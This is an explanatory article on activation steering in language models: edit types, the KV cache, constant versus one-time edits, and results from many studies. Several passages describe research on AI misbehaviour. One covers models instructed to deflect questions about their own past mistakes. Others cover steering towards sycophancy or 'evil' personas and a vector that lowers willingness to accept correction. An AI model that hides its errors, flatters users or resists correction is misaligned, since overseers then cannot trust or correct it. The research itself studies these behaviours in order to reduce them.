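# Editing a language model's activations: once or at every step, whole layers or selected components

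## Where and when a model's activations can be edited

Activation editing changes what a language model writes by altering some of its activations, the intermediate results it computes from a particular text. Activations last only while the model is processing that text, whereas the model's weights are set in training and stay the same from one request to the next. Fine-tuning changes the weights and prompting changes the text, but activation editing changes neither. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name "activation engineering" for this technique. Researchers have used it to make models less toxic, more truthful or less likely to flatter.

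An edit to a model's activations can change everything at one layer of the network or only a few chosen parts, and it can be made once or at every token the model generates. What each choice involves depends on how the network is built.

### One token's path through the network

The models in this literature are decoder-only transformers, networks that predict the next token of a text (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2-XL, a small OpenAI model from 2019 that much early work used, the list has 1,600 entries. This vector is the starting state of the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer then computes two results and adds both to the stream:

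h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the stream after layer ℓ. Each layer only adds to the stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the view of the stream as a shared channel through which all parts of the network communicate.

The attention part consists of heads that work in parallel. Each head reads the stream at the current position and all earlier ones, and adds its own contribution at the current position. The feed-forward part reads only the current position. It consists of neurons, and each neuron computes one number, its activation, which sets how strongly a fixed vector belonging to that neuron enters the stream. Each dimension of the combined head outputs also sets the strength of a fixed vector, as *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) points out. Turning one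 of these numbers up or down therefore changes how much of one particular vector enters the stream.

Before each of the two parts, the model normalises the stream, rescaling the vector to a standard size. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) explains that this is necessary because the stream is a sum of more and more vectors, so its length grows with depth. The size of an edit therefore matters only relative to the stream it is added to. Turner and colleagues used a vector for anger that, at a strength that worked, was nearly ten times as long as the stream. They roughly estimated that about 90% of what the next layer received came from the edit and the rest from the prompt, yet the model still wrote English.

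After the last layer the model normalises once more and multiplies by a matrix U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

P(next token) = softmax(U · norm(h(final)))

An edit can affect only the computation that comes after it. For example, an edit to the stream after layer 12 at the fifth token can alter layers 13 and above at that token and, through attention, at every later token, but it cannot alter earlier layers or earlier tokens. It can also change which token the model picks, and that token then passes through all the layers like any other. The survey *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller introduction to the architecture.

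### Prefill, decoding steps and the KV cache

The model first processes the whole prompt in parallel, in a pass called prefill. This pass produces the first output token and a store of intermediate results called the KV cache, as *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (2026) describes. The model then generates one token per decoding step.

The K and V stand for keys and values. At every layer, attention computes a key and a value for each position. The key determines how much weight a later token gives to that position, and the value is what the later token takes from it. Since later tokens cannot influence earlier ones, these vectors never change once the model has computed them, and it would be wasteful to compute them again. In the notation of *PrefillShare* (2026), slightly simplified, with F for the model, C for the cache and y for the output tokens:

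prefill: (y₁, C) = F(prompt, empty cache)

decoding: (yₜ, ΔC) = F(yₜ₋₁, C), after which ΔC joins C

After prefill, the model no longer uses the prompt's residual stream, and later tokens can draw on it only through the cached keys and values. An edit at a prompt position therefore affects later text through the cache, apart from its effect on the first output token. Prefill also produces that first token, so an edit that starts only with the decoding steps comes too late to change it. This hardly matters in a long answer, but it would matter a great deal in a test where the whole answer is the letter A or B.

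### Adding a vector and multiplying by a gain

Almost every method in this field makes one of two basic edits, or a variant of them. The additive edit is

h′ = h + αv

where h is the activation, v a steering vector and α the steering strength. Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, apply exactly this formula during ordinary cached decoding, in models of up to 70 billion parameters. The multiplicative edit is

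a′ = g·a

where g is the gain. A gain of 1 leaves the activation as it was, 2 doubles it, 0 silences it, and a negative gain flips its sign.

Multiplying an activation a by a gain g is the same as adding (g−1)·a to it, so the size of the change depends on the activation itself. If a neuron's activation is zero on some text, a gain of 100 does nothing. An added vector makes the same size of change whether or not the text is related to the behaviour in question. Addition is therefore better for introducing something absent, but it is also more likely to interfere where nobody wants it to.

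A steering vector has to come from somewhere, and the usual recipe is a difference of means. The researcher runs the model on examples that show a behaviour and on matching examples that do not, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = mean(activations with the behaviour) − mean(activations without it)

Suppose a residual stream had only two dimensions, and three flattering answers gave the activations (3, 1), (5, 2) and (4, 3), while the three matching frank answers gave (1, 1), (2, 3) and (0, 2). The means are (4, 2) and (1, 2), so the difference between them is v = (3, 0). The individual pairs differ by 0, −1 and +1 in the second dimension, but these differences average to zero. If a new state is h = (1, 5), adding 0.5v gives (2.5, 5) and subtracting 0.5v gives (−0.5, 5). Multiplying only the first dimension of h by 2 gives (2, 5). Multiplying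 the whole state by 2 gives (2, 10), which also doubles whatever the second dimension represents.

*Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering*, a post from the summer of 2023, computed a vector from Llama-2-7B's activations on 5,000 pairs of texts that differed only in whether the final answer agreed with the user. The model has 32 layers, and the activations came from the last token at layer 29. Computing the vector took about half an hour on one GPU. Adding it lowered the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and subtracting it raised the score.

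### From the start of the prompt to every generated token

Activation addition, introduced by Turner and colleagues, needs only one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The researcher runs the model on each prompt, records the residual stream entering a chosen layer, and subtracts one recording from the other, position by position. They then multiply the difference by a strength and add it to the residual stream of the user's prompt at the same layer, starting at the first token. Since the contrast prompts are usually shorter than the user's prompt, the edit covers only the first few positions.

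They illustrate this with an imaginary model whose stream is a single number for each token. On the prompt "I love dogs", the values at layer 6 are 20 for "I", 35 for "love" and 5 for "dogs". Adding a wedding vector of 36 to the value for "I" raises it to 56 and leaves the other two unchanged at that layer. The model then runs as usual, and attention spreads the change to "love" and "dogs".

In GPT-2-XL, adding the vector at the best layer made more than 90% of completions mention weddings, against about 2% without it. But the method was fragile. Adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" did not work, one vector at strength 100 produced garbled text, and the anger vector did not carry over to a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. Turner and colleagues found that editing later positions steered more strongly, but that editing the very last position of the prompt reliably broke the syntax. They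 suspected, but did not test, that after an edit there the model cannot incorporate the added vector through its usual attention processing.

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023; also cited as Rimsky et al., 2024) changed both the vector and the positions where it is added. Their vector is the mean difference in activations over many multiple-choice questions, each run once with the answer letter that shows the behaviour and once with the other letter. They add it at every position after the user's prompt. Panickssery argued at the time that a vector averaged over a large dataset is less noisy and captures the intended behaviour more closely, so she saw little reason to expect it to work especially well at one position. She thought it better to see the vector as a general push on the output distribution towards one class of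 answers.

This argument is sensible, but it rests on how the vector is made and does not measure what the schedule contributes. The vector and the schedule changed together, so the better reliability of contrastive activation addition is not by itself evidence for continuous intervention. Panickssery and colleagues also noted that adding the vector at every position limits how large the edit can be before the text gets worse, and suggested that a smaller, better-targeted set of positions might give a better trade-off. The effect on general knowledge was modest. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63 unsteered, and between 0.57 and 0.65 with the various vectors added or subtracted.

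The method is still in use. *Playing Devil's Advocate* treats it as the standard mitigation for sycophancy, but reports that it makes the model less accurate when the user is right.

### Place and time together

Both of these methods edit the full residual stream at a layer. Inference-time intervention, which Li and colleagues developed independently in 2023, shifts activations only in the attention heads where they differ between true and false statements, and does so at every position. Turner and colleagues also tried a partial version of their own method, which adds only the first n of the wedding vector's 1,600 dimensions. Wedding words became more frequent fairly smoothly as n increased, and on one of six prompts the first 1,120 dimensions worked better than all 1,600. They had expected the partial version to fail, because removing half of a vector's dimensions should generally change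 its direction a lot.

| | Once, or over the first few tokens | At every generated token |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole layer** | Activation addition: a vector joins the full residual stream at the first prompt positions | Contrastive activation addition: a vector joins the full residual stream at every position after the prompt |
| **Selected components** | Partial activation addition: the same edit, limited to some dimensions | Inference-time intervention: a shift in chosen attention heads at every position |

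Most current work edits activations throughout generation. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) describes steering as often applied to all generated tokens, and *AutoLexSteer* (2026) defines a steering vector as one added to the model's state as it generates.

The edits in the top row differ greatly in how selective they are. Adding a steering vector may change every dimension of the stream, but it moves the state along a single direction. Whole-layer amplification scales all directions, as in the step from (1, 5) to (2, 10) above, so an objection to one method doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

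### What "one-time" can mean

Claims that a single edit is enough are hard to compare, because "single" can refer to quite different experiments.

Many tests run the model forward once and score one next token. Panickssery and colleagues used 50 held-out questions per behaviour and measured the probability of the answer letter. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or modification) raised this probability from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Desai and colleagues likewise use questions that end in a single A or B. No text follows the scored token, so these results don't show whether an edit would keep working through a paragraph. Results can also differ for free text. Adding the refusal vector raised the letter probability from 0.78 to 0.86 in the 13-billion-parameter model, but in the 7-billion-parameter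 model it left GPT-4's rating of written answers at 4.62. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but it is a reason not to substitute one measure for the other.

In a second kind of experiment, the researcher edits activations at one or a few positions and then lets the model write freely. Activation addition is an example, and here the question of how long an edit lasts does arise. Software that runs without a KV cache recomputes the prompt for every new token, so it has to repeat the edit at the same positions each time. This still counts as a one-time intervention because the output is the same as with a cache.

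One can also edit the stored keys and values after prefill instead of the prompt's residual stream. An edit to the stream changes the keys and values of all later layers, whereas a cache edit changes only the selected entries. A cache edit does not affect the first output token unless the software processes the last prompt token again afterwards. Many serving systems keep the cache of a frequently used opening, such as a system prompt, and reuse it across requests, so an edit in that cache affects every request that shares the opening.

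Activation edits leave the model's weights unchanged, whereas fine-tuning can alter every weight in a single update, and the altered model then serves all later requests. Turner and colleagues call fine-tuning "ballistic" because it steers once, at training time, and activation addition "online" because the user can steer repeatedly. They also compare their vectors to "virtual bias terms", and adding a fixed vector to the residual stream at every position of every request would be arithmetically the same as adding a new bias to the weights. With activation editing, however, the user can still change or drop the vector between one token and the next.

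## Intervening at every generated token

Constant steering adds the same vector at the same strength at every decoding step. Most researchers steer this way, and they judge briefer or more selective edits against it. If the edit comes after layer ℓ, the loop runs as follows:

1. The newest token passes through layers 1 to ℓ, which produce its state h.
2. The software replaces h with h + αv.
3. The layers above ℓ process the edited state. Each of them computes a key and a value from it, stores both in the KV cache, and reads the keys and values of earlier tokens.
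4. The model turns the final state into probabilities and picks a token, which goes back to step 1.

In layers 1 to ℓ, the cache holds exactly what an unsteered model would have computed from the same tokens. In the layers above, the entries for generated tokens reflect the edit for as long as the system keeps the cache.

Implementations differ in where steering begins. In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) do not steer the prompt, so the unsteered model still chooses the first token of the answer. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tried both steering the response alone and steering the prompt as well.

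Papers also measure the strength α in different units. Herbster and colleagues scale their vector so that α = 1 equals the average gap between good and bad examples. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) sets the size of the edit as a fraction of each token's own state, so α = 0.3 adds a vector 30% as long as that state. A strength of 2 in one paper may therefore change the state about as much as a strength of 0.3 in another.

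### How the pushes add up

Each new token receives the edit directly and also receives some of it indirectly, through cached keys and values that the model computed from edited states. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) argues that small changes compound this way across layers and timesteps into "oversteering", which makes the text worse. It proposes editing the cache once instead.

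A simplified calculation illustrates the compounding. Suppose the edit adds 2 to every generated token along the direction v, and each layer above the edit adds to the current token a tenth of the average over earlier tokens. Suppose the prompt has 100 unedited tokens and attention weighs all tokens equally. After 100 generated tokens, half of the tokens that a new token attends to carry the edit, so the next layer adds 0.1 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.1 to the 2 added directly. After 900 generated tokens, that layer adds 0.18. It can never add more than 0.2, because attention weights sum to one.

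The indirect push levels off as the text gets longer, but it compounds from layer to layer. Once nearly everything in the context carries the edit, each layer increases the push by a tenth, so a push of 2 grows to about 5.2 over ten layers. These numbers are only an illustration, because real attention is selective, normalisation shrinks large states, and later layers may counteract the edit. Still, the example suggests that a strength that suits the first sentence of an answer may be too high late in a long conversation, when most of the context is steered text.

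Steering also affects later tokens through the words already generated. If steering has put "wedding" into the text three times, even an unsteered model reading that text is more likely to write "wedding" again. This effect doesn't depend on the cache, and the averaging described above doesn't limit it. It is probably part of why constant steering towards a few words makes the model repeat them in a loop.

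### The case for repeating the edit

The main argument for steering at every token is that the edit keeps acting when the text drifts. If the user changes the subject, or the answer slides back into the model's default manner after a few paragraphs, the next token still gets the same edit. The way the answer begins also matters less, because if chance produces a bad first sentence, the edit still acts on the second.

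Herbster and colleagues also cite Qi and colleagues (2025), who found that safety training mainly governs the first few output tokens. A model may have learned to open with a refusal without learning much about how to continue if the opening goes wrong. Herbster and colleagues conclude that safety in the early tokens is not enough and that a defence should act throughout generation. But the finding is about training, and an activation edit at the first few tokens might affect later tokens more or less than training does. Finding out would require an experiment.

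The researchers' own experiments show that constant steering can remain effective against a persistent opposing influence. They used a system prompt to tell Llama-3.3-70B about a mistake it had made in an earlier session, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and to instruct it to deflect questions about the mistake. They computed an honesty vector from 50 such scenarios and tested it on 112 others. With fixed-strength steering, and with two variants that edit only some tokens, honesty reached about 62 to 77 on a 100-point scale, while coherence stayed between 87 and 89.

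They did not compare this with an edit that stops early. The instruction to deflect stays in the context, where every new token can attend to it, so a fading edit would probably do badly in this test. Results might differ when nothing in the prompt opposes the edit.

### What high strength does to the text

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, measured how much steering degrades summaries, which a reader can check against a source. They steered thirteen models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, as the models summarized chat dialogues, news articles and scientific papers in up to 50, 150 or 300 tokens. They computed difference-of-means vectors for topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity, each from 100 contrasting examples. They tried eleven strengths from −5 to 5, usually on 250 texts per setting.

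The vectors worked for every property except toxicity. In the smallest Llama model (1 billion parameters), the average sentiment of news summaries rose from −0.08 to 0.20 at strength 1 and to 0.79 at strength 2. At strengths beyond 2 in either direction, quality fell substantially in every model. The models first invented facts that fitted the steering, and at still higher strengths they repeated words associated with the vector.

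Sentiment steering produced more invented facts than readability steering. This makes sense because a cheerful summary of a grim article needs cheerful events, while a simpler summary only needs simpler words. Invented facts are arguably a more serious fault than repetitive loops, since a reader will notice a loop at once but may believe a fluent falsehood. Steering for toxicity worked worst. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, toxic text hardly appeared below strength 2, but quality dropped sharply above 1. Larger models generally tolerated higher strengths.

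*Mind the Coherence Gap*, a post about a week-long project with Llama models in 2025, gives an example of a loop. The author steered the model to be more creative and asked it for a story about a magical forest. The answer began "Ideas ideas magical ideas forest ideas creative spark ideas" and went on in the same way.

Common benchmarks can miss this kind of damage. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) steered two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters at every response token, towards or away from six personas, such as evil, sycophantic or humorous. A judge model rated 200 answers per persona for coherence, and the researchers averaged five runs. Coherence fell in both directions, but it collapsed earlier and more steeply with steering towards an extreme persona than with steering towards neutral behaviour.

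The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, dropped by at most 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at steering strengths that made the generated text incoherent. An MMLU answer can be very short, so the effects of steering have few tokens over which to accumulate. Perplexity, which measures how poorly the unsteered model predicts the text, did not reliably reflect this incoherence either, perhaps partly because repetitive text is easy to predict.

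Herbster and colleagues did find that fixed-strength steering lowered scores on MMLU and on two tests of open-ended answers, even at the settings they had chosen as best. They used larger models and different traits, so it isn't clear why the results differ. A lower MMLU score is still a warning sign, but an unchanged score is only weak evidence that longer answers are unharmed.

None of these studies compared schedules while keeping the vector and strength fixed. They measure the side effects of constant steering as people use it, and some of those effects would presumably remain with fewer edits at the same strength.

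### Across the turns of a conversation

A model processes a conversation as one growing text. Chat systems often keep the KV cache between turns to avoid recomputing it, so states edited during the first reply are still there at the twentieth, which is called KV-cache contamination. If the system instead discards the cache and reprocesses the transcript without the steering vector, the new states are unedited, but the transcript still contains the steered words. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kang and colleagues, *Prompt-Activation Duality*, for the finding that residual-stream steering degrades over ten turns.

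Herbster and colleagues saw a similar decline in coherence in one of two tests in which a second copy of the model played the user. In 20 five-turn conversations about concealed mistakes, fixed-strength steering kept the model honest and coherent. In 40 ten-turn conversations with a distressed user, it kept the model compassionate, but coherence declined. In both tests, it also led to more repetition than the two variants that leave some tokens unsteered. Unsteered models also repeat themselves more as a conversation gets longer, but steering increased the repetition further.

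Xenos and colleagues ran longer conversations on Qwen3-8B, with 20 turns of up to 300 tokens each, and kept the cache from turn to turn. They steered towards five concepts, such as islands or regulatory and pharmaceutical terms, and ran 30 conversations per method. Each conversation began with a request, followed by a fixed series of questions that made sense only in context. A judge model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for concept and for fluency, and a reply passed if it scored at least 1. The table shows the percentage of passing replies, averaged over the first three turns and over the last three.

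| Method | On concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition | 51 → 50 | 65 → 13 | 36 → 10 |
| Contrastive covariance steering | 95 → 98 | 98 → 83 | 93 → 80 |
| System prompt | 91 → 71 | 100 → 100 | 91 → 71 |
| No intervention | 2 → 2 | 100 → 100 | 2 → 2 |

Contrastive activation addition fell from 36% to 10%, and almost all of the loss was in fluency. The push towards the concept did not weaken, but the model began to repeat itself. With the system prompt, replies stayed fluent, but the concept gradually disappeared from them.

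Contrastive covariance steering, the method that Xenos and colleagues introduce, did much better on the same schedule. It also adds one vector at one layer, with the same code, but it removes from that vector anything, such as topic or style, that varies just as much in examples of other concepts. To test this, they drew about 90% of the examples behind the vectors from a single topic. The score of an unfiltered vector fell by 46%, compared with 12% for the filtered one. Constant steering adds any accidental content in the vector to every token, so a cleaner vector plausibly matters more as the conversation gets longer.

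The collapse of contrastive activation addition therefore does not show that constant steering, or keeping the cache, fails in general. Only 65% of this older method's replies were fluent even early in the conversation, and the researchers had tuned every steering method on the opening turn alone. Someone tuning for a 20-turn conversation would probably choose a lower strength.

Every method in that test kept its cache, so the test cannot separate the effect of edited states from the effect of repetitive words. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues separated these effects when they steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards six occupational roles, including a mergers lawyer and a law professor, over 30 turns. In one condition, the model reprocessed the earlier conversation without the vector before each reply. In another, it reused the cache from its steered replies.

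The researchers found no significant difference between clean and edited states in how fast the role faded (p = 0.66 for Qwen and 0.33 for Llama). On a scale from 0 to 3, Qwen's adherence to the role fell from 2.42 in the first five turns to 2.32 in the last five with clean states, and from 2.39 to 2.27 with edited ones. With only 18 conversations per condition, they could have missed a moderate difference. They also measured role adherence at strengths chosen to keep the text coherent, whereas the damage in the 20-turn test was to fluency. Contamination may still matter at higher strengths. Repeating the 20-turn test with a clean cache would show whether the loops come from the edited states or from the words.

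The same experiment suggests that repeating the edit at every token doesn't guarantee a steady effect, which bears on the argument that constant steering resists drift. Qwen's role faded under steering, and the rate was not distinguishable from that under a role prompt. In the last five turns, steering produced fully successful answers 13.3 percentage points more often than the prompt, but the researchers picked that window after seeing their first results and treat the lead as suggestive. On Llama, steering alone scored lower than the prompt over the conversation as a whole. Adding the vector to the prompt gave Qwen the highest starting score, 2.62, but the score fell to 2.21 by the end, about the same as the 2.19 for the prompt alone.

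### Compared with a plain instruction

An instruction in the prompt needs no access to the model's activations, and writing one is much easier than computing a vector. Steering therefore needs to do something that prompting can't, or do it better. AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues published in 2025, made this comparison hard to avoid. It asks a model to answer ordinary requests while working in a given concept, and a judge model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for concept (C), instruction following (I) and fluency (F). The score is the harmonic mean:

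score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, below its ordinary average of 1.67. A zero on any rating makes the score zero, so a method cannot make up for garbled text by mentioning the concept more often.

*Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) lists AxBench results for two Gemma 2 models. Prompting scored 0.731 on the 2-billion-parameter model and 1.075 on the 9-billion-parameter model, while difference-of-means steering scored 0.178 and 0.322. Raising the steering strength put more of the concept into the answers but steadily reduced fluency and instruction following.

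The gap is large, but many AxBench concepts are topics, which a model can easily mention on request. Xenos and colleagues also tested personality traits and emotions. On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, prompting scored 1.03 on AxBench and contrastive activation addition scored 0.48, but contrastive activation addition did better on emotions (78.9 out of 100, against 76.7 for prompting) and personality (77.2 against 70.4). In all three models they used, their covariance method beat prompting on emotions, personality and TruthfulQA, but not on AxBench. The comparison favours steering somewhat, because they could choose the best of eleven strengths for each vector but used one short instruction as the prompt.

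Braun and colleagues found that steering controlled summaries more strongly than prompting did in small models, but that the two were about equal in larger ones, because prompting improved more with size. Prompting also had a negligible effect on summary quality. Most of these studies used models far smaller than current commercial ones, so their results may overstate how well steering compares with prompting.

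Steering and prompting also work together. Adding an instruction lets the user steer at a lower strength, and most of the damage occurs at high strengths. In experiments by Braun and colleagues, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model needed a strength of about 1.5 to shift sentiment by half a point with steering alone, but only 0.5 when the prompt asked for the same shift. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues found that adding a weak vector to a role prompt raised the share of fully successful single answers by 5.0 to 7.8 percentage points in the settings where the text stayed coherent enough, but average coherence on Qwen fell from 95.3 to 91.7.

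Jin and colleagues took a different approach and changed the edit itself. Ordinary steering assumes that one displacement, applied in one step, suits every token. Their method, flow-based activation steering, drops this assumption. A small trained network takes the current state h and a written description c of the concept, and computes a direction. The software moves the state a short way in that direction, runs the network again from the new state, and repeats:

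hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N) · u(hₖ, tₖ, c)

Here u is the network's output, N is the number of steps, and T acts as the steering strength. The time tₖ = kT/N marks how far along the path the state is. If u were always the same vector, the N steps would add up to T times that vector, which is ordinary steering with α = T. Because u depends on the state, the path can curve, and different tokens can move in different directions.

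With three steps and T = 2, the method scored 1.015 on concepts absent from its training, against 0.762 for prompting, on the 2-billion-parameter model. On the 9-billion-parameter model, it scored 1.113 against 1.091. Jin and colleagues call it the first learned steering method to outperform prompting consistently on AxBench. The margin is clear on the smaller model, but the 0.022 margin on the larger one may not be meaningful, given that the 95% interval for the smaller model's score runs from 0.968 to 1.060.

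With a single step, the score on the smaller model fell to 0.837, which is still above prompting. Much of the improvement over ordinary vectors must therefore come from training an edit that responds to the state and the concept, with the extra steps adding to it. The method requires a trained network of 98 million parameters for the smaller model and 255 million for the larger, with about 16,000 concepts as training data. With 1,900 concepts, it still scored below prompting. The method's success suggests that applying the same displacement at every token is a weakness, but it isn't evidence against continuous intervention, because the method still edits every token.

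### Why one strength does not suit every prompt

A fixed strength moves every state by the same amount, wherever the state starts. Suppose an answer shows a concept once its state reaches 6 along v, and breaks down above 10. One prompt puts the model at 1 and another at 5. The first prompt needs a strength between 5 and 9 and the second needs one between 1 and 5, so only a strength of exactly 5 works for both.

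Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, mapped these ranges in 1.4 million steered answers from three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. They combined 150 concepts with 50 prompts and up to 45 strengths, and left out cases where the unsteered answer already showed the concept. A judge model labelled each answer as understeered (the concept is missing), successful, or oversteered (the answer is incoherent or no longer addresses the prompt). As strength rose, success first became more common and then rarer. Across all the strengths they tried, difference-of-means steering succeeded in only 16% to 22% of cases, partly because many of those strengths were too low or too high.

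The range of workable steering strengths varied most between concepts, being narrow for some and wide for others, and varied less between prompts. A strength tuned on a few prompts may therefore work reasonably well on other prompts for the same concept, but it is a poor guide for a different concept. Surface features such as emojis or capital letters were harder to steer than style or persona. On the Gemma model, difference-of-means steering succeeded in 12% of cases for surface features and 27% for the most abstract concepts.

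The starting point probably doesn't explain everything. Fan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the outcome from the model's states during the first few generated tokens. They compared each steered state with the state an unsteered model would have had on the same words. The most informative measurements were of the change's direction, such as whether it still pointed along v in later layers, while its size was less informative. The same push apparently keeps its direction through the network in some cases but not in others, and making it stronger won't necessarily correct its direction.

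The classifier scored about 0.72 out of a perfect 1 on new concepts with difference-of-means vectors. It recognised oversteering best and often mistook successes for understeering. When used to rank strengths for each prompt, it found a working one almost as often as an exhaustive search (about 98%), with about 11% of the generated tokens. Tuning the strength for each prompt is therefore practical, and some methods also change it from token to token.

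More than three quarters of the classifier's predictive weight came from the first two generated tokens, so the outcome can usually be predicted early. This does not show whether the later edits were necessary, because the steering continued to the end of every answer. Testing that requires stopping the edit after the opening tokens, as prefix steering does.

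## How a brief edit goes on acting after it stops

After a steering edit stops, it can still affect later tokens, because the model computes them using earlier results that the edit changed. If the software edits activations only at the last prompt token, the edit can affect the rest of the answer through the keys and values that layers above the edit stored at that position, and through the first output token, whose selection the edit influenced.

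### From the edited position to later tokens

*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* uses "vertical" for an edit's spread through the layers above it and "horizontal" for its spread to later tokens. A brief edit's effect on every output token after the first depends on the horizontal spread.

The simplified calculation used earlier for constant steering suggests that a brief edit has little effect on later tokens through the cache alone. In that example, each layer adds to the current token a tenth of the average over earlier tokens. If the edit adds 2 at only the last of 100 prompt tokens, the next layer adds 0.1 × 2/100 = 0.002 to the first generated token. After 900 generated tokens, it adds only 0.0002, whereas constant steering would still add the full 2 directly. A brief edit can have a substantial effect on later tokens through the cache only if attention concentrates on the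 edited position or the edit is much larger. Real attention heads often concentrate on a few positions, so the effect may be larger than this example suggests.

Later tokens can also relay the edit. A token that attends to the edited entries stores its own keys and values, which contain a trace of what it read. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) tested this kind of relay without steering, by giving models a code to remember and a cache that keeps only the most recent 512 positions, so the code's own entries eventually dropped out. Some models, most successfully Mistral 7B and Meta's Muse Glimmer, could still pick the right code from four options by using the entries of later tokens. The task was synthetic and the number of models small, but the result shows that information can outlast the cache entries it came from.

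A brief edit can also have a lasting effect through the words the model generates, and a very small change to them can be enough. Suppose an unsteered model opens its reply to a harmful request with "Sorry" 10% of the time. After "Sorry" it goes on to refuse in 95% of cases, and after any other opening in 5%, so it refuses 14% of requests overall. If an edit raises the chance of "Sorry" to 90% and has no other effect, the refusal rate rises to 86%. The model completes each refusal without further editing because texts that begin with "Sorry" usually continue that way.

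### Moving a single edit to a later token

Making the same edit at different points in an answer can show how much the opening matters. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, did this with an edit that makes a model reason before it answers. They found the edit with a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites an activation as a long list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero. On 1,000 school-level maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark, they compared the features under a prompt asking only for the answer with those under a chain-of-thought prompt, which asks for step-by-step reasoning. They then steered the features that differed most, one at a time, and kept those that improved the answers.

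The edit raises a feature's value a, measured before the autoencoder sets small values to zero:

a′ = a + α · (average size of a)

The software translates the resulting change back into the residual stream and adds it there. Because the edit is additive, it works even when the feature is inactive.

In their main experiments, He and colleagues made this edit only at the first generation step, that is, at the last prompt token during prefill. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets.

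| Model | Answer-only prompt | Same prompt, one edit | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5% (17) | 73.3% (83) | 79.3% (234) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7% (12) | 88.8% (53) | 96.1% (268) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9% (14) | 60.6% (357) | 59.7% (400) |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% (32) | 60.0% (141) | 61.1% (421) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4% (6) | 74.0% (243) | 78.1% (193) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.2% (5) | 70.9% (101) | 92.7% (181) |

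In the two Llama models, the researchers edited a single feature. In the others they edited five or ten.

A single edit thus changed how the models wrote for dozens or hundreds of tokens, although the prompt told them to answer without explanation and that instruction remained available at every later token. In the Qwen models, the edit even overrode a control tag that switches reasoning off. This qualifies the earlier expectation that a fading edit would do badly against an opposing instruction. The results may differ because a model that has begun to work through a problem is likely to continue, whereas a model that should stay honest through several questions could deflect at each new one.

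The first words of the answer show how this works. Without the edit, the 8-billion-parameter Llama's most likely first tokens included "$", "16" and "12", which begin a bare answer. With the edit, the most likely was "Let", as in "Let's".

To test timing, He and colleagues edited the same Llama model at one decoding step and varied which step it was. Earlier edits consistently worked better. When they steered only the top-ranked feature, the effect dropped sharply for edits after the first step and soon approached the unsteered baseline. When they steered the top ten features together, the effect weakened gradually as they moved the edit later, and the answers were longer. They conclude that a single feature can start the reasoning if it acts early enough, but that sustaining the reasoning and putting it into words depend on several features.

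The sharp drop also has a simpler explanation. Many of the unsteered answers end after about three tokens, so an edit at the fifth step often has no answer left to change. Even at the second step, the model may already have written "$16". The experiment therefore shows that an edit has to come before the answer is determined, which in this task happens at the first word. It doesn't show that edits become less effective later in a long text, where the model still has new choices to make. Making the same edit at the start of the fourth paragraph of an essay would test that.

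The model's own activity follows a similar pattern. Under an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, the feature peaks early in the answer and then fades quickly, so reasoning apparently continues without a constant signal here too. He and colleagues describe the feature as an indicator of a reasoning mode. But its activation had a correlation of only 0.14 with the type of prompt over 200 problems, so the feature is a poor indicator, even though editing it works well.

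Starting a behaviour may also be easier than preventing one. To suppress reasoning in Qwen3-4B, the researchers subtracted the contributions of 25 features throughout the prompt and the answer. Accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, although the answers stayed about the same length. They did not try a brief suppression, so we don't know whether one edit can switch reasoning off as effectively as it switches it on.

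The choice of direction mattered as much as the timing. A difference-of-means vector, added at the same first step, reached 68.4% on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, but only 34.6% on Qwen3-4B and 16.2% on Gemma-3-4B. A brief edit may therefore fail because of the vector used rather than because the edit is brief.

### When an edited token can stand in for a prompt token

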